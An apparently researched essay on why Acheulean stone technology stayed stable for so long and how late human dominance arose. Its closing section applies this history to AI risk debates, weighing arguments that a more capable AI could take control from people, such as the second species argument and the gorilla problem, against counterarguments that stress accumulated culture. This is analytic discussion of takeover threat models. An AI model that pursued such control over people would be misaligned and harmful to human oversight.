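Weak copying explains the cores at Canteen Kopje less well. A narrow, pointed outline is the most common shape throughout a layer about two metres thick, and the makers almost always struck the last flake from the same side. Right-handedness and the way andesite breaks may account for some of this, but people who could not learn the method from one another would probably not all have settled on the same complicated arrangement.

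Good copying could also have kept handaxes the same, so their long persistence is not evidence of poor copying. Corbey and colleagues proposed partial genetic control, but they found that most authors since 1990 had explained the stability of handaxes by cultural transmission. Key also suggests that effective transmission may have kept Oldowan and Acheulean tools stable.

Sterelny and Hiscock (2025), in *Farewell to Behavioural Modernity?*, argue that imitation was never the main obstacle. Cobbles differ in shape and in how they break, so nobody can make a handaxe by repeating a fixed series of movements. Many other skills that foragers built up over generations, such as tracking animals, do not consist of set movements. Their argument is a good reason not to infer poor imitation from slow change, but it does not show that *Homo erectus* learned well in other ways.

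### Groups that died out with their inventions

Hopkinson and his co-authors think that Acheulean hominins were inventive but lived in groups that did not last long enough to pass their inventions on. They borrow from ecology the idea of a metapopulation, a regional population made up of local groups, some of which die out while others split and found new ones. An invention starts in one group and is lost if that group dies out before anyone else learns it. Handaxe making was much less likely to be lost, because whoever moved into the empty land probably made handaxes too. A metapopulation could therefore keep an old technique for a million years while repeatedly losing new ones.

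Large groups last longer because they can survive a run of bad luck in births and deaths. A large range also helps, because a group can find food elsewhere when the climate ruins part of its land. So does living close to other groups, which makes it easier to take in new members. People in poor habitats have the most reason to try something new, but their groups are small and short-lived, and migrants mostly come from richer areas. Hopkinson and colleagues infer that the inventions people most needed were among the least likely to spread.

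A rough calculation with made-up numbers shows what this explanation requires. Suppose each group leaves one successor group on average, with the number following a Poisson distribution, and a new technique passes only to successors. The technique then has about a 2 per cent chance of surviving 100 rounds of replacement. If it is useful enough that groups with it leave 1.1 successors on average, it has about an 18 per cent chance of spreading indefinitely. The chance that six such useful techniques would all fail is about 31 per cent, and for 12 it is about 10 per cent.

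Group extinction can easily account for the loss of techniques that made little difference to survival. But if prepared cores gave their users a clear advantage, and hominins invented them many times, at least one version should have become widespread much earlier. In that case, something other than group extinction must have prevented their spread. For example, successor groups may have failed to learn the method.

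The evidence for small, scattered groups is indirect. In Europe, people carried stone much further after the Acheulean and began to use both lowlands and uplands regularly, which suggests that their ranges had grown. The usual estimate that *Homo erectus* lived in groups of just over 100 is based on brain size. Sterelny and Hiscock doubt that brain size limits group size in this way, because people also keep track of one another through names, stories, dress and shared roles.

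*Homo sapiens* lost techniques too. Sterelny and Hiscock describe a site in southern Africa where people made flasks from ostrich eggs and heated stone in a distinctive way from about 90,000 to 80,000 years ago, after which both practices disappeared. Other regional techniques of the Middle Stone Age also vanished after some thousands of years. Later people may have differed from the makers of handaxes mainly in how many inventions they had at any one time.

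### Limits of hands, minds and language

Hominins may also have been unable to improve on the handaxe until their hands or brains had evolved further. Key's review describes how tools and bodies could have changed together through gene-culture co-evolution. Individuals with better hands or brains benefit more from tools and leave more descendants. Those descendants use tools more effectively and depend on them more, which strengthens selection for the same traits. A technology could stay the same for a long time if improving it required a biological change first.

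Key's clearest examples concern the hand. A *Homo erectus* hand bone from 1.42 million years ago has a projection that steadies the middle of the hand under heavy loads. Key also suggests that preparing a core's striking platform, a technique he dates to about 500,000 years ago, required hands much like ours. Language might have been another limit. Key thinks it may have been necessary for the first handaxes, and he links more complex language to the later Acheulean.

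Much of this is conjecture, as Key says. The projection on the hand bone may have made large tools possible, or it may have evolved because hominins were already using them. Few hand fossils are known from the species that made handaxes.

Prepared cores are a problem for this explanation. Li's team infer that the makers of the Victoria West cores prepared steep striking platforms, although the final blow removed the evidence. If they are right, hominins were doing this hundreds of thousands of years before Key's date. In any case, some hominins about a million years ago had the dexterity and foresight to shape a core for a flake they had not yet struck. Li's team see this as an advance in cognitive ability. But an evolved ability should not disappear when a technique does, unless the population that had it also died out.

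Biology explains the beginning of the Acheulean better. According to *The evolution of hierarchically structured communication*, almost everyone accepts that handaxes required better planning and control of action than earlier tools. Sterelny and Hiscock agree that the hominins of 800,000 years ago almost certainly had skills beyond those of the earliest *Homo*, but they reject the claim that each later change in technology reflects a change in individual ability. They point out, for example, that the full set of skeletal features typical of *Homo sapiens* appeared perhaps 200,000 years after the first fossils that some researchers assign to the species.

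Limited ability could still have mattered if only a few people in each generation could master making prepared cores. A small group might then lose the method when one or two of its skilled makers died.

### Growing up, and learning from few people

*Innovation, life history and social networks in human evolution* (Sterelny 2020) links the slow uptake of innovations to how hominins grew up and whom they knew. Hopkinson and his co-authors describe one way this could have worked. *Homo erectus* females probably had their first child at about 15 or 16, within the range for living people. But childhood and adolescence were relatively short, leaving less time to learn and experiment. Young people also had to find a place in a small group where everybody knew them, and breaking with custom may have done them more harm than good.

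Young learners may have been more important innovators later. Wilkins (2020), in *Learner-driven innovation in the stone tool technology of early Homo sapiens*, argues that some of the variety in early *Homo sapiens* tools came from children and adolescents. A learner who tries to reproduce a result without copying the exact method may find a different one. Studies of fossil teeth suggest that Neanderthals and early *Homo sapiens* grew up more slowly than earlier hominins, which would have given their young more time to find new methods.

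Contact with other groups also matters. Sterelny and Hiscock cite research estimating that over a lifetime a typical forager sees hundreds of other people make tools. A *Homo erectus* child in an isolated group would have seen far fewer and been less likely to meet anyone with an unusual technique.

Short childhoods and small networks can explain why new techniques were rare and spread slowly, but they less easily explain why an established technique disappeared. As Hopkinson and his co-authors point out, the conformity that makes a small group resist a new technique would also help preserve it once the group had adopted it. Their explanation of the loss therefore depends on the group dying out.

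### From watching to explaining

Changes in teaching could also have determined the speed of cultural change. Colagè and d'Errico tried to reconstruct these changes in teaching by estimating the least demanding way each of their 103 cultural traits could have been passed on. They based their estimates on experiments, studies of living societies and the opinions of other specialists.

| Period (years ago) | Main way of passing on skills |
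|---|---|
| 3.3 to 2 million | Watching at close range while the maker ignores or tolerates the learner |
| 2 million to 400,000 | Intentional demonstration, for example with slower or exaggerated movements |
| From 400,000–300,000 | Demonstration with explanation |
| After about 75,000 | Explanation during the work, and increasingly without it |

For most of the Acheulean, toolmakers taught by demonstration with little explanation. This might help explain why prepared cores did not last. The purpose of shaping a core becomes clear only with the last blow, so a maker who can explain it in advance has a better chance of passing the method on.

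The scenario cannot test that idea, however, because Colagè and d'Errico inferred the teaching from the difficulty of each trait. Their method largely guarantees that harder traits go with more elaborate teaching. They also dated traits from when they appear consistently, because they wanted skills that people had passed on for many generations, so they dated Levallois flaking to 400,000 years ago and left out the scattered prepared cores before it.

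Colagè and d'Errico's timeline supports a slow pace of lasting innovation. Only seven of its 103 traits date from between 2 million and 600,000 years ago. They found no abrupt change in transmission at any point, which they consider incompatible with the idea that a single biological change produced the modern mind.

### A tool that people chose not to change

Finkel and Barkai (2018), in *The Acheulean Handaxe Technological Persistence*, suggest that hominins preferred to keep the handaxe as it was. They argue that Acheulean groups depended on meat and fat from very large animals and needed handaxes to cut up the carcasses. In their account, people tended to copy the majority, and this habit became a norm. Experimenting with an essential tool could be risky, whereas people could innovate more freely in other areas.

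A norm about handaxes would explain why hominins kept the handaxe while they changed other things. At Gesher Benot Ya'aqov, for example, knappers used various methods to strike large flakes, but the way they turned those flakes into handaxes and cleavers hardly changed over the whole sequence. Victoria West cores could be a similar case, since they were a new way of producing blanks for an old tool. But such a norm gives people no reason to abandon a new way of making the blanks.

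The variety of handaxes is a more serious problem. According to Hopkinson and his co-authors, the richest sites contain handaxes of practically every form, and even the famously standardised ones from Boxgrove in southern England vary more than archaeologists usually recognise. Any norm must have been loose, perhaps that a competent adult should carry a large tool with a long edge. Copying the majority also cannot explain why groups on different continents would keep the same norm for a million years after losing contact, unless the tool kept proving useful.

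### A tool that was already good enough

The handaxe may have persisted because it worked well enough. *The origin of the Acheulean*, a study of an early site at Olduvai Gorge, concludes that hominins developed large cutting tools because they had heavier work to do. The new tools let them cut tougher materials, apply more force and work for longer. Once a tool could do this, a thinner or more symmetrical version might have saved too little effort to justify the extra work of making it.

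If handaxes persisted because they were good enough, they should vary with the task and the available stone. They did at Melka Kunture, where Méndez-Quintas and colleagues found great variation but no steady improvement. This explanation does less to explain why some makers took so much trouble over symmetry, or why workmanship improved before about a million years ago, as Muller's team found from scans. It also does not explain why hominins invented so few other things, since a tool for butchery is no help in catching fish or carrying water.

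Hopkinson and his co-authors think prepared cores refute the explanation. They ask why prepared cores did not spread for hundreds of thousands of years if they were better, and why people eventually adopted them across Africa and western Eurasia if they were not.

One possible answer is that prepared cores became more useful over time. Flakes of a predictable shape are more useful to people who fix stone points to handles, and there is little evidence of hafting before about 500,000 years ago. Earlier knappers at Canteen Kopje had large andesite boulders and wanted blanks for handaxes. People who moved to a place with only small cobbles would have had no use for the method, so it could disappear without the population dying out or copying it badly. Hopkinson and his co-authors say that a trait's value depends partly on what else a population does, which weakens their objection.

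### How much of the sameness is real

Archaeologists recognise the Acheulean mainly by its handaxes. They usually call a collection with handaxes Acheulean, but may assign one with prepared cores and no handaxes to the Middle Stone Age. Part of the Acheulean's uniformity therefore comes from how they define it. The tools vary within the Acheulean, though. A classic study sorted British handaxes into seven groups by shape, and cleavers are common in Africa and India but largely missing from north-western Europe.

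Coarse dating can hide change as well. Rivers have moved and mixed the tools at many sites. Even the undisturbed land surfaces at Boxgrove probably combine what several generations left behind. If a group improved its tools for 500 years and then lost the improvement, archaeologists would probably see only a mixed collection.

Better dates and finer categories might show that some prepared-core methods lasted longer than they now seem to have, but the handaxe's long persistence would still need explaining. Hopkinson and his co-authors, who stress local variety more than most, still consider the long-term stability of the basic toolkit beyond dispute. *The mirror cracked* (2015) proposes a "variable equilibrium", in which handaxes varied with local circumstances but did not become more refined or symmetrical in the long term. *Modeling Effects of Local Extinctions on Culture Change and Diversity*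 similarly describes a record in which the same forms and methods recur at different times and places.

### Which explanations can be true together

| Explanation | What we would expect | Does it explain prepared cores that appear and vanish? | Other evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak copying | Skill stays near what one maker can work out | Yes, but not their consistent layout at Canteen Kopje | Modern adults can work out simple flaking alone; fine handaxes remain disputed |
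| Small, scattered groups | Many local inventions, few of which spread | Yes, especially if they brought little advantage | People later carried stone further; group sizes are uncertain |
| Limits of hand, mind or language | New techniques follow biological change and then last | It may explain why they were rare, but not why they vanished | Handaxes needed more control than earlier tools; hand fossils are few |
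| Life history and networks | Few innovators and slow uptake | It explains rarity, but needs groups to die out | Later hominins grew up more slowly |
| Conservatism | Handaxes stay the same while other things change | No, though it allows new ways of making blanks | Finishing methods were stable in Israel; handaxe shapes vary widely |
| A good enough tool | Tools change with the task and the stone | Yes, if the benefit was local or temporary | Handaxes at Melka Kunture fit this pattern |
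| Coarse dating and broad labels | Better dates reveal more change | Some methods may not have vanished when they seem to | The basic toolkit still lasted over a million years |

Several of these explanations support one another. Small groups, short childhoods and few outside contacts would have made it harder for an invention to spread. A group with only one or two skilled knappers would have been especially likely to lose a difficult method. If the handaxe was also good enough for most work, a group that lost a new technique would have survived without it.

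Other explanations conflict with each other. If no maker could learn more than an individual could invent, no inherited know-how could be lost when a group died out, and a norm of copying the majority's technique could not have kept handaxes stable. The conflicting explanations could each be true at different times. Makers of early handaxes may have relied on individual invention, while those at Canteen Kopje learned a method from others.

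The handaxe could have been good enough for its users and also protected by a norm, as Finkel and Barkai propose. But the two explanations differ on what would have happened if someone had made a much better handaxe. People should have adopted it if the old one persisted only because improvements brought little benefit, but they might have rejected it if a norm protected the old one.

Biological limits can be combined with almost any of the other explanations, as long as they only made new techniques difficult. The claim that no Acheulean hominin could manage a prepared core is false. The evidence best fits a pattern in which most groups kept a useful basic tool, while a series of more specialised techniques seldom spread far. It is still unclear how much of this pattern was due to group extinction and how much to changing needs. A closely dated series of sites along the Vaal could help by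 showing whether Victoria West cores disappeared when people left the area or while they were still living beside the same boulders.

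## When hominins became dominant and what changed

Stone technology became much more complex after about 600,000 years ago, when hominins probably already relied on accumulated know-how. If that know-how made humans dominant, dominance should have come afterwards. Researchers can roughly date several signs of dominance, which appeared at very different times: how widely hominins had spread, whether they displaced other large animals, how many there were, and how much they and their livestock contributed to mammal biomass (the combined weight of all living mammals).

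### A wide range with simple tools

*Homo erectus* had spread from Africa into Eurasia by about 1.8 million years ago, according to Key, more than a million years before stone tools show clear accumulation. It eventually reached China, and no living ape has a comparable range. The first great expansion therefore did not require accumulated know-how of the kind archaeologists can detect.

Other animals have spread as widely as *Homo erectus* without becoming dominant. Grey wolves, for example, live across much of Eurasia and North America. As far as archaeologists know, *H. erectus* never settled Australia, the Americas or the high Arctic.

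Early *Homo* also competed with large predators for food. *Computer vision supports primary access to meat by early Homo* argues that 1.84 million years ago hominins reached carcasses while plenty of flesh remained, and may already have hunted regularly. But carnivores still ate hominins long afterward. *Pleistocene Hominins as a Resource for Carnivores* describes a hominin thigh bone from Morocco, about 500,000 years old, with carnivore tooth marks. The animal may have killed the person or scavenged the body.

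### Hominins and the carnivores of East Africa

Four million years ago, East Africa had many more kinds of large carnivore than it does today, including sabre-toothed cats, bears and giant otters. In *Brain expansion in early hominins predicts carnivore extinctions in East Africa*, Faurby, Silvestro and colleagues (2020) tested whether hominins helped drive them out. They used 279 fossil records of 88 carnivore species, only nine of which still live in the region.

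The team divided the carnivore species into two groups, above and below a body weight of 21 kilograms. Smaller carnivores live mostly on many small animals, while larger ones depend on a few big kills, so hominins who took carcasses or hunted the same prey would have harmed the larger species most. The team then estimated extinction rates over time and compared them with temperature, rainfall, water shortage, forest cover and hominin brain size.

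Extinction rates stayed constant for small carnivores but rose sharply for large ones. The rise closely matched both the growth of hominin brains and the shrinking of forests, but not the other three factors. Brain size and forest cover changed so closely together (R² = 0.87) that the fossils could not show which mattered.

Faurby's team tried to separate them with two further comparisons. In present-day Africa, large species make up a smaller share of carnivores where human influence is heavier and where rainfall is higher, while forest cover has no consistent effect. When applied to past climates, these relationships predict almost no change in that share over four million years, but the fossils show a steady decline. North America also lost forest, but the share of large species among its carnivores rose from 34–37 per cent before the Pleistocene (which began about 2.6 million years ago)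 to 42–43 per cent during it.

The African comparison is weak evidence about the distant past. Today's carnivores are only the ones that survived, and human influence now includes farms, roads and guns. The North American comparison is more useful because hominins were absent for nearly all of that time, but the two continents differed in many other ways.

The timing is also surprising, because the best-fitting model has hominins affecting carnivores for the whole four million years, starting well before the oldest known stone tools. Faurby and colleagues suggest that early hominins scavenged carcasses or drove carnivores off them, perhaps with thorny branches. *Early Pleistocene faunivorous hominins were not kleptoparasitic* accepts the link with brain size but argues that early Pleistocene hominins hunted small and medium-sized animals instead of stealing food. However, brain size does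 not measure how many hominins there were or how much meat they took, and any other cause that strengthened steadily over the same period could fit about as well.

Faith, Rowan and colleagues (2020) reviewed this and similar claims in *The uncertain case for human-driven extinctions prior to Homo sapiens* and found no compelling evidence for any of them. They criticised the data analysis and argued that long-term environmental changes weaken the case further. The *Mail & Guardian* reported that Faith considers the spread of grass the most likely cause of the extinctions.

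Werdelin and Lewis's *Temporal Change in Functional Richness and Evenness* (2013) reports that East Africa had the most carnivore species between 3.6 and 3.0 million years ago. Afterwards, new species appeared much less often, while extinctions at first increased only somewhat. The early decline therefore came partly from a lack of new species to replace those that died out. This is another difficulty for explaining the decline by competition for carcasses, which accounts more directly for extinctions.

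Early hominins may have weakened the large carnivores, but the evidence does not establish it. If they did, hominins with very simple technology, or no technology that has survived, could already change which other species lived around them. That would be a form of power, but far from dominance across most habitats.

### The loss of the largest mammals

The evidence is much better for the last 125,000 years. *Body size downgrading of mammals over the late Quaternary* (Smith, Elliott Smith and colleagues, 2018) compared extinctions in this period with those of the previous 65 million years. For each interval, it estimated how much a tenfold increase in body mass raised a species' odds of dying out.

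Over most of those 65 million years, large mammals were no more likely to die out than small ones, even when the climate was changing quickly, but in the last 125,000 years they were far more likely to die out. The average species that died out was 100 to 1,000 times as heavy as the average survivor. This was true on every continent and among both plant-eaters and meat-eaters.

The losses broadly followed the spread of hominins. Average body mass fell by half in Eurasia and by about nine-tenths in Australia, which *Homo sapiens* reached 60,000 to 50,000 years ago. The average hardly changed in the Americas until people arrived about 15,000 to 13,000 years ago, then dropped from 98 kilograms to 7.6 in North America. Smith and colleagues think that efficient long-range weapons made the American extinctions worse.

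Climate change is the main alternative explanation for the extinctions. In *Global late Quaternary megafauna extinctions linked to humans, not climate change* (2014), Sandom and colleagues found little association between how severely the climate changed in a region and how many of its large mammals died out. Most of the extinct species had also survived earlier ice ages. A later review, *The late-Quaternary megafauna extinctions*, also finds little support for climate as a major cause. It reports that only 11 of 57 plant-eating species weighing a tonne or more survived.

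Species that survived also became rarer. *Worldwide Late Pleistocene and Early Holocene population declines in extant megafauna* used the genomes of 139 living species to estimate their past population sizes. Declines became universal between 76,000 and 32,000 years ago, and the spread of *Homo sapiens* fits them better than climate does.

The extinctions may have begun before Smith's record does, since large mammals were already more likely to go extinct in its oldest interval, 125,000 to 70,000 years ago. By then, African mammals were on average only about half as heavy as those of Eurasia or the Americas. Smith's team suggest that hominins had been hunting them for much longer. If so, the effect is not specific to *Homo sapiens*, but we can't tell from a difference in average size when the losses happened or who caused them.

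### Numbers before and after farming

People were still rare when they helped destroy many of the largest animals on Earth. *Circling the drain* puts the human population at about 4 million 11,000 years ago, around the beginning of farming. According to *Livestock–wildlife interactions*, it reached about 600 million by 1700, over 6 billion by 2003 and more than 8 billion by 2023. On these figures, the population doubled about every 1,500 years between the beginning of farming and 1700, and about every 90 years from then until 2003.

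The table gives estimates of land mammal biomass, in millions of tonnes, to show how much of the living world this growth took over. Most come from Our World in Data's *Almost all of the world's mammal biomass is humans and livestock* (2025). The human figure for 10,000 years ago assumes 4 million people weighing 50 kilograms on average.

| Time | Humans and domestic mammals | Wild land mammals | Human and domestic share |
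|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 years ago | Close to zero | 120 | Close to zero |
| 10,000 years ago | 0.2 | 90 | 0.2% |
| 1850 | 200 | 50 | 80% |
| Today | About 1,100 | About 20 | 98% |

Greenspoon and colleagues (2025) estimate in *The global biomass of mammals since 1850* that in the 1850s wild mammals, including whales and other marine mammals, still weighed about as much as humans, livestock and pets combined. Today humans make up 36 per cent of all mammal biomass, livestock and pets 59 per cent, and wild mammals 5 per cent, with farmed pigs alone weighing as much as all marine mammals.

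Estimates for wild mammals are uncertain even now, because researchers have global counts for only about 6 per cent of land species. A rival method, extrapolating from local population densities, gives 55 million tonnes for 158 species. Greenspoon, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024), in *Reply to Santini et al*, object that this implies implausibly large populations. Even if 55 million tonnes were right for all wild land mammals, wild species would make up less than a tenth of the total.

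*Underrated past herbivore densities could lead to misoriented sustainability policies* stresses that estimates for the distant past are even rougher. If wild mammals 10,000 years ago weighed several times as much as the table suggests, the human share would have been even smaller. Human dominance in this sense is very recent, and Our World in Data attributes the growth behind it to extra energy and food from fossil fuels, synthetic fertiliser, better crops and cleared land.

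### The lag

| Sign of dominance | Approximate date | Compared with 600,000 years ago |
|---|---|---|
| Decline of East African carnivores, if hominins caused it | From 4 million years ago | 3.4 million years earlier |
| Hominins in both Africa and Eurasia | 1.8 million years ago | 1.2 million years earlier |
| Extinctions concentrated on large mammals | By 125,000 to 70,000 years ago | Up to about 500,000 years later |
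| People on every habitable continent | 15,000 to 13,000 years ago | About 585,000 years later |
| Humans and domestic animals outweigh wild mammals | Since the 1850s | About 600,000 years later |

If accumulation began about 600,000 years ago, people took more than 23,000 generations to settle every habitable continent. Accumulation may have been necessary for dominance, but it did not lead to dominance quickly. The lag would be longer if accumulation began earlier, perhaps with wooden tools that have rotted away, and shorter if it began later. But even a later start could not plausibly remove the gap between the appearance of complex stone tools and the growth of a large human population.

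Slow compounding could produce a long period of apparent insignificance followed by rapid expansion, so a long lag does not by itself show that something else had to change. Suppose useful knowledge grew by a made-up rate of 0.03 per cent per generation. Nobody would notice such growth in a lifetime, but after 23,000 generations knowledge would have grown about a thousandfold, with half of the increase coming in the last 58,000 years. Real growth was surely less regular, since groups also lost techniques.

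Neanderthals are a more direct problem for the idea that accumulation leads to dominance. They used prepared cores and mounted stone points on handles, and their brains were about as large as ours, but they stayed within part of Eurasia and died out. Smith's team cite an estimate that the hominin population of western Europe had grown tenfold by the time *Homo sapiens* replaced Neanderthals there. Accumulated technique did not protect Neanderthals from a species that also had it and perhaps had more people or better-connected groups.

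### The cognitive niche

The psychologist Steven Pinker attributes human success to a combination of reasoning, language and cooperation. In 2010 he defended the idea that people occupy a "cognitive niche", a term John Tooby and Irven DeVore introduced in the 1980s. Plants and animals evolve defences such as poison, armour or speed over many generations. A person who works out how to build a trap or remove a poison can overcome these defences within days, too quickly for the other species to evolve a response.

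Language makes such discoveries more valuable because people can share knowledge without losing it. A hunter who explains how to catch fish can still catch them. People share knowledge more readily if they cooperate and can expect something in return. Pinker argues that the three abilities evolved together, each making the others more useful.

Pinker's account fits the extinctions well, because large mammals breed slowly and would have had particular difficulty evolving defences against a new way of hunting. It also allows for accumulation, since people who reason and talk will build up knowledge, but Pinker attributes this largely to their understanding of cause and effect. He points to foragers who track animals by reasoning from faint signs.

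### The cultural niche

In their 2011 reply, *The Cultural Niche*, Boyd, Richerson and Henrich accepted that people may be cleverer than other animals, but argued that nobody is clever enough to work out alone how to live in even one habitat. People succeed because they learn most of what they need from others, often without understanding why it works.

In one of their examples, pregnant and breastfeeding women on some Fijian islands follow taboos against eating the large fish and other sea creatures most likely to carry dangerous toxins. The women mostly could not explain how the taboos protected them. A useful practice can therefore spread and last without anyone understanding it, as faster wheels did in Derex's chains of volunteers. However, someone may once have understood the danger, and later generations may have kept only the rule.

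People live in both the Kalahari and the Arctic with the same kind of brain, which gives this account some support. The growth of the human population from 4 million to more than 8 billion also gives it some support, because it happened without any comparable change in the brain. Differences in individual ability cannot explain that growth, though reasoning may have contributed to every invention behind it.

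### Lost explorers

Boyd, Richerson and Henrich used failed expeditions as a natural experiment. In 1845 Sir John Franklin left Britain with two ships to look for the Northwest Passage. Ice trapped the ships near King William Island, in the Canadian Arctic. After two winters there, the 105 surviving men abandoned the ships and set out on foot, and all died. Netsilik Inuit had lived in the area for generations, hunting seals at breathing holes in the ice, making warm clothes from skins and building houses from snow.

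Franklin's men had normal human brains and every reason to find food, but they did not work out how to live there. The Norwegian explorer Roald Amundsen spent two winters on the same island in the early twentieth century. He learned from the Netsilik how to dress and travel, and his expedition fared far better.

Henrich later described a similar case from Australia. In 1861 Robert Burke and William Wills ran short of food at Cooper Creek, where the Yandruwandha people ate cakes made from nardoo, a fern. The explorers gathered and ate nardoo too, but grew weaker and died. They had apparently not followed the full Yandruwandha method of preparing it, which reduces a substance that destroys vitamin B1. Their companion John King survived because the Yandruwandha took him in.

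These cases are less controlled than an experiment. Twenty-four of Franklin's men had died before the rest left the ships, and the survivors may have been too ill to hunt or learn. The land supported the Netsilik in small groups that moved with the food, and might not have fed another hundred people however skilled they were. The men also had ship's provisions for most of their stay, so they had little need to learn local methods until it was too late.

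The cases were also chosen because they ended in failure. Alexander Selkirk, a Scottish sailor, survived alone on a Pacific island for more than four years, starting in 1704. But the island had a mild climate and goats that earlier visitors had left, and Selkirk had a gun and a knife. His survival suggests that the amount of local knowledge a newcomer needs depends heavily on the place.

Even with these objections, the expeditions are good evidence that intelligent adults cannot quickly replace local knowledge in a harsh environment. They are weaker evidence against Pinker, because his account also depends on people sharing what they know, and Franklin's men failed largely because they lacked what their neighbours knew. The cases also cannot show whether the Inuit and Yandruwandha acquired their methods by reasoning, by copying lucky accidents or both.

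The two accounts therefore disagree mainly about how good culture arises, and less about whether people need it. If most useful practices began with someone who understood the problem, better reasoning should greatly speed up accumulation. If people mostly kept whatever happened to work, the number of people trying things and the accuracy of their copying should matter more. Archaeologists can find the results of invention but rarely the reasons for it, so they cannot easily tell these possibilities apart.

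### One history with many causes

Hominins changed in several ways while their knowledge grew. Their brains grew from less than 500 cubic centimetres to around 1,500 over roughly the last four million years. Key describes research that found larger brains in Middle Pleistocene *Homo* from steppe and grassland and linked them to more complex hunting of large animals. As with tools and the hand, either change could have driven the other.

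Cooperation may have changed how people responded to a good idea. *Shared intentionality, reason-giving and the evolution of human culture* describes an experiment in which chimpanzees learned one solution to a problem and then saw three others use a different one. They kept to their own method even when the new one would have brought a larger reward. If early hominins behaved like this, improvement would have stalled once everyone had a method that worked.

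O'Madagain and Tomasello think teaching broke this deadlock. People who had to hunt together needed capable partners, so experts had a reason to teach. Clear evidence of such collaboration dates from about 400,000 years ago. Language later allowed people to teach general rules, such as how to prepare every kind of flatfish, instead of demonstrating each case. This could explain part of the lag, but stone tools and bones give little direct evidence of when people began to teach or speak in these ways.

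Climate could also have delayed human population growth. In 2001 Richerson, Boyd and Robert Bettinger argued that the last ice age was too dry and too variable for farming, with too little carbon dioxide in the air for crops to grow well. On this view, people might have known enough to farm long before the climate allowed it. Farming then began independently in several parts of the world within a few thousand years, which suggests that a shared external change mattered.

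Only one lineage has become dominant in this way, and researchers cannot rerun its history with larger brains but no language, or with language but no accumulated technology. Farming began independently in several places, which allows some comparison, but all of these cases involved *Homo sapiens*, who already had language, extensive cooperation and many skills learned from earlier generations.

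## The argument from animals and handaxes to AI engineering

Two opposing arguments about AI and power start from the history of human dominance. The better-known one is that this history shows AI to be dangerous. In AI Impacts' *Second species argument for AI x-risk* (existential risk), the premises are that people usually get the land that other animals also want, because people are more cognitively capable, and that AI will become more capable than people. The conclusion is that people will then lose control of the future, as other species lost it to them.

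The computer scientist Stuart Russell uses the term "gorilla problem" for the question of whether people could keep their supremacy in a world with much more intelligent machines. The philosopher Nick Bostrom has argued that chimpanzees and Neanderthals did not switch humanity off because humans anticipate threats and plan around them, and that a superintelligent system would do this much better. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares also treat intelligence as the source of human power in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

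Some arguments that AIs could surpass humans already give culture a large role. Joe Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022) attributes achievements such as the city of Tokyo to cognitive abilities that people use together, along with the culture and technology they inherit. Carlsmith adds that brains are limited in size, energy and signalling speed, and considers it very likely that artificial systems could learn and reason much better. *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023) also holds that language, culture and other products of collective intelligence helped humans become dominant. It still predicts that AIs will outcompete people, partly because people have difficulty acting in very large groups. To answer these arguments, a critic who shows that culture explains human dominance must therefore also show that AIs could not use culture as well as people do.

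### The argument in four steps

The opposing argument draws on tool-using animals and early hominins:

1. Some animals and many hominins had individual toolmaking skill for millions of years without becoming dominant.
2. Hominins became dominant only after they had accumulated knowledge over many generations.
3. Individual engineering ability, even if it is superhuman, therefore does not give power by itself.
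4. An AI that relied on engineering alone would therefore not take control.

Katja Grace, a researcher at AI Impacts, and the philosopher Neil Levy supply most of the reasoning, although neither defends all four steps. In *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, Grace (2022) compares Alice, a genius in the Stone Age, with Bob, an average person in present-day America. Alice might struggle all day to get a pot of water, while Bob can order drinks, furniture and electronics from across the oceans. The intelligence that gives Bob this power is mostly that of Alice and everyone who lived between them. He also benefits from better coordination through banks and instant messaging, while Alice had an occasional meeting of several tribes.

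Levy (2016) argues in *The Earthling's Secret Weapon* that people overrate intelligence because they picture human success as in *The Martian*, a film in which a stranded astronaut survives by scientific ingenuity. He contrasts this "Martian model" with the expeditions of Franklin and of Burke and Wills, which failed for lack of local knowledge. If human success did not come from sheer intelligence, we should be less confident that a more intelligent machine would have power over us.

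The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor question the word "intelligence". In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, they compare AI with electricity and the internet and object to treating it like a separate species. Wladawsky-Berger (2025) quotes their proposal to divide intelligence into capability and power. By power they mean the ability to change one's environment. On this view, people today have much the same biology as Stone Age people but far more power, because they have better knowledge and tools.

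### Toolmakers that never became dominant

New Caledonian crows and *Homo erectus* made tools without becoming dominant, but this is weak evidence about what engineering ability can do. They were less able than modern engineers and also passed on less knowledge, and either difference could explain their lack of power.

Grace and AI Impacts also point out that elephants are much more intelligent than gnats or moths but have not come to dominate them. This is good evidence that the more intelligent species does not always prevail. But intelligence might bring power only above some threshold, perhaps the level needed for language or for reasoning about unfamiliar problems. If elephants, crows and *Homo erectus* all fell below that threshold, they would not have become dominant even if intelligence does bring power above it.

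Early *Homo sapiens* provides a cleaner comparison. According to an article in The Conversation, the first members of our species, about 300,000 years ago, had brains at least as large as ours, and brain shape was essentially modern by 100,000 years ago. If the brain was as modern as the braincase, these people could in theory have discovered relativity. Yet people were still rare when farming began, nearly 90,000 years later. Human power has grown enormously in the past 100,000 years, even though ability seems to have changed little.

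Archaeologists disagree about how suddenly behaviour changed. Discover describes thousands of generations of stasis before people began to behave in modern ways 50,000 to 60,000 years ago, and Levy uses a similar date. American Scientist's *Refuting a Myth About Human Origins* disputes that there was a sudden revolution. It traces the idea to a marked change in European stone tools, from which researchers generalised to the whole species after a conference in the late 1980s. If there was no late revolution, people may have behaved in modern ways much earlier, but populations still grew only long afterwards.

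Skulls do not preserve the brain's wiring, so researchers could have missed some change in ability. Even so, early *Homo sapiens* is good evidence that roughly modern ability with a small stock of knowledge does not quickly bring dominance. It does not show how much more ability would add to a large stock.

### What natural selection rewarded

Evolution never optimized for technology, which is another reason for caution in using animals as evidence about AI. The AI researcher Paul Christiano made this point in his 2018 essay *Takeoff speeds*, replying to people who expected AI to improve very suddenly. They had reasoned that human brains differ only modestly from chimpanzee brains, yet humans are vastly more powerful, so a modest improvement in an AI might have an equally dramatic effect.

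Christiano answered that selection had favoured chimpanzees that survived and bred, and had done little to favour designing technology, doing science or accumulating culture. Simple changes might therefore have made chimpanzees much better at all of these. AI developers try to make their systems useful, so he expected them to find such changes along the way instead of stumbling on them all at once.

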